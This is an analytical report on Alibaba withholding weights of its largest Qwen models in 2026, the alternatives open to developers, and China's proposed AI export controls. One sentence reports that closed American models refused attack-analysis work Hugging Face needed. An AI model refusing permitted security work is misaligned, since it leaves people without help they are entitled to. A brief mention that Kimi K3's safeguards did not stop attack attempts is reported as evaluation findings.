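| Hosting firms | New large Qwen models to sell | Both of those models, if Alibaba grants a licence |
| Academic researchers | New large models to study | The same two models, for those with the hardware |
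| Public projects | A newer large model to adapt and republish | The same two models, with licence conditions |

Users of small models arguably gained in April. Qwen said that its new 27B model beat the old 397B one on all the main coding tests, with a file one-fifteenth the size. That is Alibaba's own comparison, but Georgi Gerganov's experience supports a more modest version of it. Gerganov created llama.cpp, which many people use to run models at home. In June he wrote that he had used Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for six weeks to help maintain his software, on tasks he called "small" and "mundane". He said he would use it more if he had less of other people's code to review.

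Companies that ran the 397B model on their own servers had the clearest loss, and the August releases only partly made up for it. The new flagship won't fit on the machines they bought for the old one and, unlike the 397B model, can't read images. Flash-Next is a more practical replacement. Willison ran heavily compressed copies of it, 73 and 79 gigabytes in size, on a small Nvidia desktop computer, so a server built for the 397B model should have more than enough memory. Its licence also allows companies to use it internally without asking permission.

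Hosting firms lost new products but little of their existing business. Novita, for example, replaced its older Qwen models with the open 27B and 35B versions of Qwen3.6. But a closed flagship keeps hosts from serving customers whom Alibaba can't. In a Hacker News discussion that mfiguiere (2026) started, one programmer complained in April that Alibaba's coding subscription, through which he hoped to use Qwen3.6-Plus, had been out of stock for a week. If the model had been open, he could have tried another host.

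How much academics lose depends on what they study. Lambert said in July that much language-model research is now designed around small Qwen models, and Alibaba has kept most of those available. The closing did more harm to studies of how a model's abilities change with size, because the two open Qwen3.6 models are nearly the same size. The August releases widened the range again, but Flash-Next has a different design from the other two Qwen3.8 models, so researchers could not easily separate the effects of size and design.

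Public projects such as AI Singapore's Sea-Lion need weights more than most users do, because they exist to publish a model that others can run, so Alibaba's tuning service cannot help them. But few were likely to adapt the largest Qwen anyway, because teaching a model a new language usually means further training of all its weights. By the 16-byte rule, that takes more than 6 terabytes of memory for a 397B model. Projects that work with a 27B or 35B model lost nothing in April. Any that adapt the August flagship would probably have to pass Alibaba's licence conditions on to their own users.

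### How developers reacted

Many individual developers saw little change. In the April Hacker News thread *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview*, a developer called fr3on argued that the Qwen models that "actually matter" are the open ones people run on their own hardware. The Italian company noze took the Qwen3.6 releases as good news for businesses planning to run models in-house, because the first downloadable model came out only about two weeks after the paid service. It called "hosted first, open right after" a consistent pattern. The pattern has since held for the small models, but for only one of the flagships.

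In *The open-source runway*, Jordamøn (2026) accused Alibaba of pulling up the ladder, and gave people who make images and video as an example. Alibaba had released versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its video model, Wan, with open weights, and together they had more than 30 million downloads. It then kept versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 closed. More than 100 developers supported a request on GitHub for the weights of 2.5, but Alibaba had not published them by April. On Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models, developers were still adapting the older versions. The experience of video makers is perhaps a better guide to the effects of a lasting closure than that of language-model users, who got a new open flagship from Alibaba after four months.

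Developers disagreed about whether the small models were good enough that the closure didn't matter. In a May thread on Hacker News, one user called a fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B "not far at all" from closed models if it has the right tools. Another, who used the 27B version, did not think it was close, except perhaps on small, easy tasks. By August, Willison was calling Qwen3.8-27B "truly astonishing". On Artificial Analysis's index, as the firm scored it then, the model had come within a point of two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Willison also found that it spent far too long reasoning by default.

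These comments come mostly from individual programmers who write in English and enjoy running models at home. They are good evidence that such people lost little. A bank that had built a system around the 397B model is unlikely to complain on Hacker News, so the lack of loud protest from large users is weaker evidence that they lost little.

### Why released weights stay available but lose value

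If Alibaba deleted every Qwen model from its Hugging Face account, other people would still have copies. When Willison first ran Qwen3.6-27B, his software downloaded a compressed copy from Unsloth, a company that repackages models, and saved it on his computer. Alibaba controls neither Unsloth's copy nor his. The permissions in the Apache 2.0 licence are irrevocable, so people who comply with its terms can keep using and sharing those copies even if Alibaba releases its next model under a different licence.

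A saved model doesn't change, so it becomes outdated. It has no information about events after its training data ends, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Alibaba has not disclosed that cutoff date for its August flagship. Connecting a model to a search engine helps with recent facts, but it helps less when the model learned an old version of a code library and keeps writing code in that style. Agent software changes too, and a model may be clumsy with a way of calling tools that became common after it was trained. Fine-tuning can fix some of this, but it costs more for larger models.

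Competition may reduce a model's value faster than outdated knowledge does. The 397B model was the best open Qwen in February, but 65 days later a 27B model beat it at coding in Qwen's own tests. A company that had bought servers for the 397B model could still use it, but now had far more hardware than its coding work required.

People who fine-tune models can reuse some of their work. A LoRA adapter made for the 397B model will not fit the 2.4T one, because the two models' matrices have different shapes and the adapter was trained to correct different weights. The training examples and tests are still usable, and they are often the most expensive part to make. A developer who keeps both can use them to fine-tune a new open model when one appears, from Alibaba or anyone else.

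## Whether other open models can replace Qwen

Developers have changed their favourite family of open models twice in three years. In December 2023, models from the French company Mistral were the base for 57 per cent of new derivatives. Meta's Llama then took over, peaking at 44 per cent in August 2024. By February 2026 Llama was down to 11 per cent, and Qwen had most of the rest. Qwen could lose its place too, but its users would find good replacements more easily for the large models than for the small ones.

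### How quickly developers left Llama

Llama lost users fastest on OpenRouter, where switching was easiest because customers can change models by editing a name in a program. Lambert and Brand found that Llama processed 37.4 per cent of the tokens OpenRouter reported for open models in January 2025. By August, it had no model among the ten most used. Llama's share of new derivatives fell a little more slowly. That share stayed at about 10 per cent throughout the last year of their data, so most of the drop from 44 per cent must have come between August 2024 and spring 2025.

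People who had already built something on Llama mostly kept using it. Total Llama downloads rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, long after new projects had moved to Qwen. In May 2026 an 8B Llama from July 2024 was still the most downloaded model of its size. Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that people set up many open models once and never replace them if they work well enough. If Qwen followed the same pattern, developers could stop choosing it for new projects within a year but keep it in existing ones for much longer.

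But developers left Llama because they found something better, not because Meta stopped publishing it. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 a month after Llama's peak, and Meta's Llama 4 failed to win them back in April 2025. Alibaba's small models are still among the best, so most Qwen users have no such reason to leave. Llama users also had an obvious replacement in Qwen, which came in a similar range of sizes, while Qwen users have to choose among half a dozen families, most of which cover only part of Qwen's range.

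### What Sea-Lion did

AI Singapore's Sea-Lion is the best-known project to have moved to Qwen. It had never depended on Meta alone, although TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) describes the move as a simple change of supplier. Sea-Lion's third version came in two editions, one built on Meta's Llama and the other on Gemma, Google's family of open models. AI Singapore built the fourth version on Gemma 3 in August 2025, three months before it announced the Qwen edition.

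| Date | Sea-Lion version | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | v4, 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
| November 2025 | v4, 32B | Qwen3-32B |
| May 2026 | v4.5, 27B and a smaller model | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 |
| September 2026 | v4.8, 30B and 120B | Not named; sizes match Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |
| November 2026 | v5, five sizes | Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma |

Qwen appealed to AI Singapore largely because of its language coverage. Qwen3-32B covers 119 languages and dialects, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba Cloud also promoted AI Singapore's new Sea-Lion model as small enough to run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, in *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025). Computer Weekly presented it as an alternative to Western-centric models, which often handle Southeast Asian languages poorly.

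Technical help may have mattered too. Alibaba supported the Qwen edition, and Google had given similar support to the Gemma edition. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, the team trained the Gemma edition on Google's cloud, where software improvements increased the amount of text it could process by up to 23 per cent. Neither company's account is neutral, but both suggest that a national project can get help from whichever supplier it chooses.

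The Qwen edition's extra training used 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. The Gemma edition's had used 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, according to Featherless' *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* (2025). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A 32B model trained on 100 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.9 × 10²² operations, or 13,300 hours on one processor doing 400 trillion operations a second. At $3 an hour, the computing would cost about $40,000. The same calculation for the Gemma edition gives about $170,000. A government programme can easily afford either, although these estimates leave out failed runs, staff and the collection of the text.

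AI Singapore supplied regional data and tested the result. The Qwen edition came first among open models under 200B on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test of Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore had made a similar claim for the Gemma edition in August, in its *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT-NVFP4* (2025). Not all users followed the move to Qwen. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4*, a page last updated in June 2026, gives download counts of 1,320 for the 32B Qwen edition and 1,260 for the main 27B Gemma edition.

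AI Singapore kept using Qwen after April 2026. It released SEA-LION v4.5 on 20 May, four weeks after Alibaba published Qwen3.6-27B. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced that the release came in Qwen and Gemma editions, both trained with stronger models as teachers. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* identifies the Qwen edition's teacher as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Alibaba's open flagship from February.

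That choice of teacher shows how closing a flagship can harm people who publish only small models. AI Singapore trained the 27B model on the 397B model's token probabilities, which customers of a closed model such as Qwen3.6-Plus normally cannot get. The project could keep using its February teacher but could not replace that model with a newer Qwen of similar size.

AI Singapore apparently still depends on Qwen. LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, a catalogue page, lists a version 5 released in November, with Qwen editions labelled 397B-A17B, 27B and 9B. Only Qwen3.5 has a 397B-A17B model, so AI Singapore seems to have built on a nine-month-old flagship. A much newer 2.4T model was available, but it needs six times the memory and comes with licence conditions. LLM Reference's *AI Singapore* lists the 397B edition under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache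 2.0.

The smallest version 5 models use Nemotron and Gemma, according to the same catalogue, so Sea-Lion has added suppliers without dropping Alibaba. *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page from Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, IMDA, likewise says the project builds on leading open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A small company would struggle to adapt and test three model families at once.

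### Replacements for the large models

Before April, many people who wanted a large open model had already chosen a model other than Qwen. On Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric, which adjusts downloads for a model's size and age, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20 after 30 days and the 397B Qwen model scored 10. After 90 days, Kimi K2.5 scored 9.6, GLM-5 7.4 and the Qwen model 5.9.

Cursor had also chosen Moonshot before Alibaba closed its flagships in April, building its Composer 2 coding model partly on Kimi K2.5. Cursor is a well-funded American company, so its choice is good evidence that a business can build a serious product on a large open model other than Qwen. Cursor still depends on a Chinese company, though, having switched from one to another.

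In July, Lambert and Brand put Moonshot and Z.ai in their top group of open-model developers, with DeepSeek and Alibaba just behind. Brand had been programming with Moonshot's 2.8T model, Kimi K3. He thought it was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or 5.5 and liked how simple its code was, but OpenAI's coding tool found unusual cases that Kimi had missed. He found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 less capable but much faster, and good enough for routine clean-up. He suggested using Kimi to direct the work and GLM for the smaller tasks.

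The other two large candidates suit narrower purposes. Lambert said that most people preferred the smaller "Flash" version of DeepSeek V4 to the full model, and called it an "absolute workhorse". He described Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, as a one-trillion-parameter model with decent but not leading scores. It is attractive because the company designed it for fine-tuning and sells a fine-tuning service. These are two experienced users' opinions about real work, not the results of controlled tests.

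Test results conflict on how Moonshot's newest models compare with Qwen's. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said the model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* (2026). But Kimi K3.1 leads Qwen4-Max by a wide margin on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores that Stan cites. A buyer therefore has no clear reason to think that the large model they would get by leaving Qwen is weaker.

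Kimi K3 is far too big for a company whose servers were built for the 397B Qwen. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is closer in size, with 550 billion parameters. Nvidia released it on 4 June, in the middle of Alibaba's four-month gap, under OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models (Nvidia, 2026). At 4 bits per weight it needs about 275 gigabytes of memory, compared with 200 for the Qwen model. But it uses 55 billion parameters for each token, while the Qwen model uses 17 billion, so each token takes roughly three times as much computation. The company could keep its existing servers but might find that they handled far fewer requests.

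The licences vary more than the models' abilities do. Kimi K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to models to get Moonshot's agreement. DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-5 use the MIT licence, which has no such requirement. A hosting company that objects to Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Max would gain little by moving to Kimi K3, but a bank using a model internally could choose any of the three.

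### Replacements for the small and middle sizes

Qwen has more small models near the top of the download lists than anyone else, but not the most downloaded model in every size class. The table compares the leading Qwen model with its leading rival, using Lambert and Brand's counts from May 2026.

| Size class | Leading Qwen model | Downloads | Leading rival | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B | 108m | Gemma 3 1B | 36.5m |
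| 1B to 5B | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8m | Llama 3.2 1B | 68.6m |
| 7B to 9B | Qwen2.5-7B | 133.8m | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4m |
| 10B to 50B | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.6m | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3m |
| 50B to 100B | Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.3m | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6m |
| 100B to 250B | Qwen3-235B | 4.4m | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8m |
| Over 250B | Qwen3.5-397B | 3.8m | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8m |

In every size class from 7B up, the most downloaded model comes from one of Qwen's rivals, and in those below 250B the rival is American. Two of these leading models are Llamas from 2024, so the table partly reflects older models. But OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, under the Apache 2.0 license. After six months, the 120B version had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size.

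Nvidia was also gaining ground in mid-sized models before Alibaba released new ones in August. Nemotron 3 Super, a 120B model from March, had about 60 per cent more downloads than Qwen3.5-122B in the first two months after release. In August, while Alibaba was promoting Qwen3.8-27B, Nvidia released a smaller mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) recommends the model for fine-tuning and distillation, and it has the same permissive licence as the Ultra model.

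Nvidia's models are less suitable than Qwen for many languages. Nvidia (2026) lists seven languages for Nemotron 3 Super: five European languages, Japanese and Chinese. A developer in Jakarta or Yangon would probably have to train it further to get the results that Qwen gives without extra training. Nvidia also recommends at least eight 80-gigabyte data-centre processors for the uncompressed model, so it cannot replace a Qwen model that runs on a home computer.

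Gemma competes with Qwen more directly, because Google publishes models small enough for phones and laptops. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 license, so a company can adapt and sell it on the same terms as most small Qwen models. In July Lambert said Gemma was "really matching" Qwen in adoption but might be harder to use for research, and that it could take Google several more versions to change this.

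The published totals do not support the first part of that judgement. In Hugging Face's summer count, Google had about a fifth as many downloads as Qwen in 2026, and Gemma's share of new derivatives had been about 10 per cent. Lambert gave no figures, and he may have been comparing recent models of similar size. If so, Gemma could be doing as well as he thinks without yet having much effect on the totals. His remark is better evidence that Gemma is a credible choice for new projects than that it has caught up.

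Judged by current use, Mistral is the weakest candidate. Its models had 124 million downloads by January 2026, but those in the May download lists all date from 2023 and 2024. Its early 7B model is under Apache 2.0. European customers may want to try Mistral's newer models because they prefer a European supplier, but the download figures give little sign that many people have tried them.

The main reason to stay with Qwen at these sizes is quality. Its 27B and 35B models have scored well on Artificial Analysis's index, and someone who can run only a small model gets unusually good results from them. But Lambert has warned that open models are uneven, so a rival with a lower average score could still be better at the task a particular business needs. A company automating several tasks would probably need to try more than one family.

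### What a switch costs

A project that switches to a different base model can't carry over its fine-tuned weights, just as an adapter made for one Qwen model does not fit another. It also has to redo any merging, the method AI Singapore used to combine the weights of several models for Sea-Lion 4.5, because merging generally works only when the models share a base.

Model families also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a Burmese document comes to 2,000 tokens in one model and 3,000 in another. At the same price per token, the second model costs 50 per cent more, and a context window of the same size fits only two-thirds as many such documents. Different tokens also make distillation harder, because it is easiest to compare two models' predictions token by token when both divide text the same way. A developer distilling from a Qwen model therefore has a good reason to choose another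 Qwen model as the student.

Developers who switch models also have to change settings and software, even between versions of Qwen. AI Singapore notes in its sample code for Sea-Lion 4.5 that Qwen3.6 no longer accepts a typed command that turned off reasoning in Qwen3. With reasoning off, users also have to penalise repetition, or the model may repeat itself. Small differences like these can break a working product, and developers may find them only by running it.

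Testing is the most careful part of the work. AI Singapore runs each of its tests eight times and averages the results. Linguists and native speakers adapted some of the tests from English. AI Singapore can reuse the same questions for a new base model, but it has to repeat the runs and investigate any language in which the model does worse. One test uses gpt-oss-120b both as the judge and as the model that others are compared with. If AI Singapore replaced gpt-oss-120b, new scores on that test would no longer be comparable with old ones.

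Researchers face a different problem, since much of their work is comparing training methods. Suppose a researcher wants to test a new method on three sizes of Gemma and compare it with five earlier methods that others tested on Qwen. A fair comparison would take 15 extra training runs to reproduce the earlier methods on Gemma. With Qwen, the researcher might be able to use the published results.

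Some of the training data may also suit Qwen best. In the July podcast with Brand, Lambert said that the leading open dataset of worked reasoning still came from QwQ-32B, an old Qwen model. Researchers had tried and failed to improve on it with answers from stronger models. Neither Lambert nor Brand knew why, but Lambert guessed that the models being trained had already learned from data too close to Qwen's. If so, switching to another model's answers would require redoing an earlier and more expensive stage of training.

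Still, researchers have changed their standard model before. Lambert recalls that scientists in the United States and China used to work on Llama before Qwen replaced it. They would need a reason to switch again, and Alibaba has so far given them only a weak one, which is that it hasn't released a new general-purpose model under 10 billion parameters since March.

### Whether the replacements will stay open

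A company that leaves Qwen because Alibaba might close another flagship could face the same risk with its new supplier. Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed in the spring but published GLM-5.3 in August. Brand said that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had repeatedly made its licences more restrictive. Tencent had loosened its terms. It used to bar people in the European Union, Britain and South Korea from using its models, but it released a more recent one under Apache 2.0.

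Developers can also remove some of a model's abilities before publishing its weights. The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026) reports that Moonshot and Tencent reduced their newest models' ability to attack computer systems. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. These steps may well prevent harm, but they might also make future open models less useful for analysing attacks. Hugging Face turned to GLM for that work in July because closed American models refused to do it.

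A single government rule could also close all the Chinese replacements at once, and a customer cannot avoid that risk by choosing another Chinese company. The Business Times links the new limits to a government proposal for an export ban on the most dangerous cyber tools. Suppose a customer relies on four Chinese developers, and each has a 30 per cent chance of closing its next flagship model for its own commercial reasons. If those decisions are independent, the chance that all four models are closed is under 1 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that one government rule closes all four, that chance rises to about 11 per cent.

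In this made-up example, adding a fifth Chinese developer lowers the risk only to about 10 per cent, because the same rule would affect that developer too. Adding an American developer with the same 30 per cent chance of closing lowers the risk to about 3 per cent. So a somewhat weaker American model can be worth testing even for a customer who expects to keep using Chinese ones.

In July, Lambert and Brand expected an American company to join the leading group of open developers by late November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection AI. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, announced an open-weight model called Beam on 5 October. The company says Beam scores about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests (The Business Times, *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection unveils open-weight AI model said to rival China offerings*, 2026). Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3,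 so on Reflection's own figures Beam matched a Chinese model from the previous generation.

American suppliers also have commercial reasons to close their best models. Google and OpenAI sell their strongest models only as services and give away smaller ones, much as Alibaba did in April. Reflection and Thinking Machines are young companies and will eventually need more revenue, so if either releases a very good open model, it might decide to sell the next one instead. Nvidia has less reason to close its models, because its main business is selling chips, and people need chips to run a free model. Its Nemotron family is therefore perhaps the safest of these for a long project, though it is not the strongest and supports far fewer languages than Qwen.

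## What Beijing may allow to leave the country

People outside China can download Chinese models only as long as the Chinese government lets developers publish them. So far the government has not stopped developers, though it could do so by law or by other means (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). But in October 2026 it proposed export controls that would cover Alibaba's largest models. Whether people can download the next Qwen flagship may therefore depend on both Alibaba and the government.

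### Xi's speech and its limits

Xi Jinping spoke in favour of open source when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Many people had begun to suspect that regulators would end open releases over safety concerns. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, took the speech to mean that China would not abandon open source. It also noted that Xi gave more attention than before to regulation and risk.

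Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, warns against treating the speech as a promise. Xi listed openness first among four principles, but security and control came second, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI. His phrase for openness comes from a 2017 government plan, written before the current kind of language model existed, where it meant sharing technology in general. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

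Chinese AI policy has moved back and forth between growth and control since 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. It attributes the swings to how confident leaders feel about Chinese technology and how well the economy is doing. After DeepSeek's success, the two diverged for the first time, as confidence rose while the economy stayed weak. If leaders tend to tighten the rules when they are confident and loosen them when they are worried, the record is a poor guide to what they will do now.

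### The July talks and the proposed tiers

Ten days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that officials had talked to large technology companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a later Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute.

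Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* says the talks began in June and that the commerce ministry led them. All of this comes from reports of closed meetings. At that stage officials had published no rule and, according to Gradient Flow, had decided nothing. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models inside China.

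Chen Bing of Nankai University presented the best-documented version of these tiers in May, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Under Chen's plan, companies could release basic, general-purpose technology after filing with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and come under export controls. Technology that bears directly on national security would normally stay closed or be opened only within strict limits.

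Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would probably rule out every good coding model, because finding faults in software is part of what such models do.

Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing was "converging" on tiered control, though they acknowledged that no law contained it yet. That was a strong conclusion to draw from scholars' proposals, reported meetings and a late-July explanation of the idea by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. The October draft made their conclusion much more plausible, although it is less strict on open releases than Chen's plan would be.

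### What the October draft counts as an export

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export "prohibited" technologies and need a licence to export "restricted" ones. The draft puts 14 technologies in the prohibited group, including the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The 26 restricted technologies include AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities and, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), core language-model technologies.

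The commerce ministry has told reporters that an export occurs when restricted technology leaves China. The ministry does not count API access as an export, because a customer in Paris who sends a question to Qwen4-Max receives an answer but not the model.

| What a developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Not an export of the model |
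| Puts a light version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar help |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar help |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |

The exemption for public technology covers models that people can already download, including Qwen3.8-Max. It does not cover the first upload of a new model, because the weights are not yet public. That upload needs a licence, which the ministry says companies will get more or less as soon as they report the export. Even an automatic licence gives the government notice of each large release. If officials later wanted to stop one, they could withdraw the automatic treatment without writing a new law.

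The draft restricts private transfers of secret technology most tightly, which has an odd consequence for closed models. If a German bank wanted a private copy of Qwen4-Max on its own servers, Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to install it there, yet it could apparently publish the same weights to the world with an automatic licence.

That makes more sense in light of Manus, a Chinese start-up whose AI agent drew wide attention in 2025. It moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and blocked the purchase in April 2026. 荣智慧 (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, argues that this case strongly influenced the new controls. Two of the transactions named in the draft closely match the Manus case: the transfer of a technology's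 ownership to a foreign party, and a foreign party's takeover of the technology's Chinese owner.

One part of the proposal took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register a listed technology with the ministry before transferring it abroad or licensing it for use there. They give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, and they judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. These requirements suit a sale better than an open release, which has no single recipient or destination. The public comment period closed on 15 November. The registration requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and the announcement set no date for that.

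ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays a statement from an account linked to state media that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them for use overseas. ChinaTechNews calls this an approval, but the announcement requires only registration. The statement came from the government's side and gave no details of the models. If it is accurate, registering an open release takes at most six days.

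### Which Qwen models the draft would cover

According to 荣, the draft restricts exports of the core technology of any language model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The draft also restricts exports of models trained on what China classes as "important" data and prohibits exports of those trained on "core" data, a more sensitive category.

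Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so it meets the size condition, but it probably falls well short of the computing condition of 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. With 71 billion active parameters, Qwen4-Max would need about 235 trillion tokens to reach that total. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Reinforcement learning and other later stages also count, but they would have to add a great deal of computing for the model to meet the condition.

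A developer could avoid the size condition by building a model of 1.9 trillion parameters, but a very good model of that size would still meet the ranking condition. 荣 places DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the world's top ten although it has only 1.6 trillion parameters, and considers it safe from the licence requirement because DeepSeek has already published the weights. Rankings differ between testers and change with every launch, so a developer may not know months before a release whether it will need a licence.

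The small Qwen models are far below these limits. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 3.8 billion active parameters, so training it on 36 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. Unless Alibaba used sensitive data, even a strict version of these rules would not restrict the sizes that account for most Qwen downloads.

### Why Beijing has let strong models out

Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent as much as the United States and was two years behind as a result. When a developer publishes a model, programmers elsewhere improve it at their own expense. Foreign hosting companies can also run it for users abroad on their own chips, which leaves the developer more of its chips for training.

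Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can tune their hardware and software to a published model. They need the help, since Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip. The third argument is security, because a ministry, bank or army that has the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off.

These last two arguments explain why China would want its own institutions to have the weights, but not why it would want anyone else to have them. Alibaba could give a model to Huawei or a ministry under a private contract. Publishing the model is simpler and avoids choosing who gets it, but a government worried about foreign users could keep most of these benefits by releasing the weights only inside China. Publication abroad is needed only to gain the work that foreign developers and hosts contribute, and the influence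 and business that wide adoption may bring.

Officials must also think the danger is small enough. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, the only country that does, already has better models. The first half of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because a criminal group could rent a server that can run a compressed 2.4T model for about $29,000 a month, at the $40 an hour assumed earlier. One server would not support a huge campaign, but it might be enough to look for weaknesses in one company's network.

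### What could change its mind

Webster thinks dissent at home is unlikely to trigger restrictions. Chinese citizens have to verify their identity to get online and to use the main platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise opposition. Developers also build some political limits into the weights. He thinks officials are confident, probably with reason, that they already control what people can say to a large audience.

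Webster worries more about a serious cyberattack. American and British government researchers found that recent Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at attacking computer systems, but that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. The main protection for now is therefore the models' limited skill, and it will weaken as they improve. Webster asks whether Beijing would accept an open model as good at finding vulnerabilities as Mythos, which Anthropic at first gave only to organisations it trusted. If criminals used a Chinese model to cause a disaster, China would take some of the blame.

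Webster doubts that a more capable model alone would change the policy. Anthropic's discoveries took a skilled security team and a great deal of computing power as well as Mythos. Foreign intelligence services already have those things and can attack China without waiting for an open Qwen. An open Qwen would make a difference only to attackers who have the skill, money and motive but lack a good enough model, and he isn't sure how many of them exist.

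Evidence that a model had helped someone design a dangerous pathogen could also lead officials to reconsider. They would have milder options than a ban, such as requiring developers to remove certain training data or make the model refuse certain requests. China seems to have started taking this approach to cyber risks, since Moonshot and Tencent have already reduced their newest models' ability to attack computers. The October draft likewise bans exports of technology for generating malicious code but promises easy licences for open releases.

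Officials may also expect some warning before a Chinese model gains a dangerous ability. If Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, as many people in Silicon Valley believe, the ability should show up in the United States first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release or ask for changes to it, though this works only for models that developers have not yet published.

### Whether state pressure closed the Qwen flagships

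The case that Beijing had a hand in Alibaba's closures rests on timing, and for April the timing is wrong.

| Date in 2026 | Government | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| January | – | Chinese media report a dispute over releasing weights |
| April | Blocks Meta's purchase of Manus | Sells Qwen3.6-Plus and Max-Preview without weights |
| June | Reported start of talks on limiting foreign access | Sells Qwen3.7-Plus without weights |
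| 17–20 July | Xi speaks in favour of open source | Promises the weights of Qwen3.8-Max |
| 12 August | – | Publishes them |
| 16 October | Publishes the draft and starts registration | – |
| 16 November | Comment period ended the day before | Puts Qwen4-Max on general sale without weights |

Alibaba closed its spring flagships about two months before the first reported talks. The Manus decision came in April, but it concerned the sale of a company to a foreign buyer. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 that same month, which a general order to close strong models would have prevented.

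The January dispute points to a commercial cause. Cheung and Wang, citing the Chinese outlet The Paper, write that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to release weights in full while managers cared more about API revenue. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. The account is second-hand, but it predates the closures and describes the choice Alibaba later made. Webster also considers business reasons the most likely explanation for April, because Alibaba is a large cloud provider.

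There is little evidence from the summer that the talks forced companies to close their models. Of the three companies Reuters named, Alibaba and Z.ai published large models in August, and ByteDance had kept its main models closed for years. Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories said around the time of the Shanghai conference that the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. They might not have admitted to such pressure if there had been any. But the leaders' account and the Reuters report could both be true, because officials can ask companies about possible limits without imposing any.

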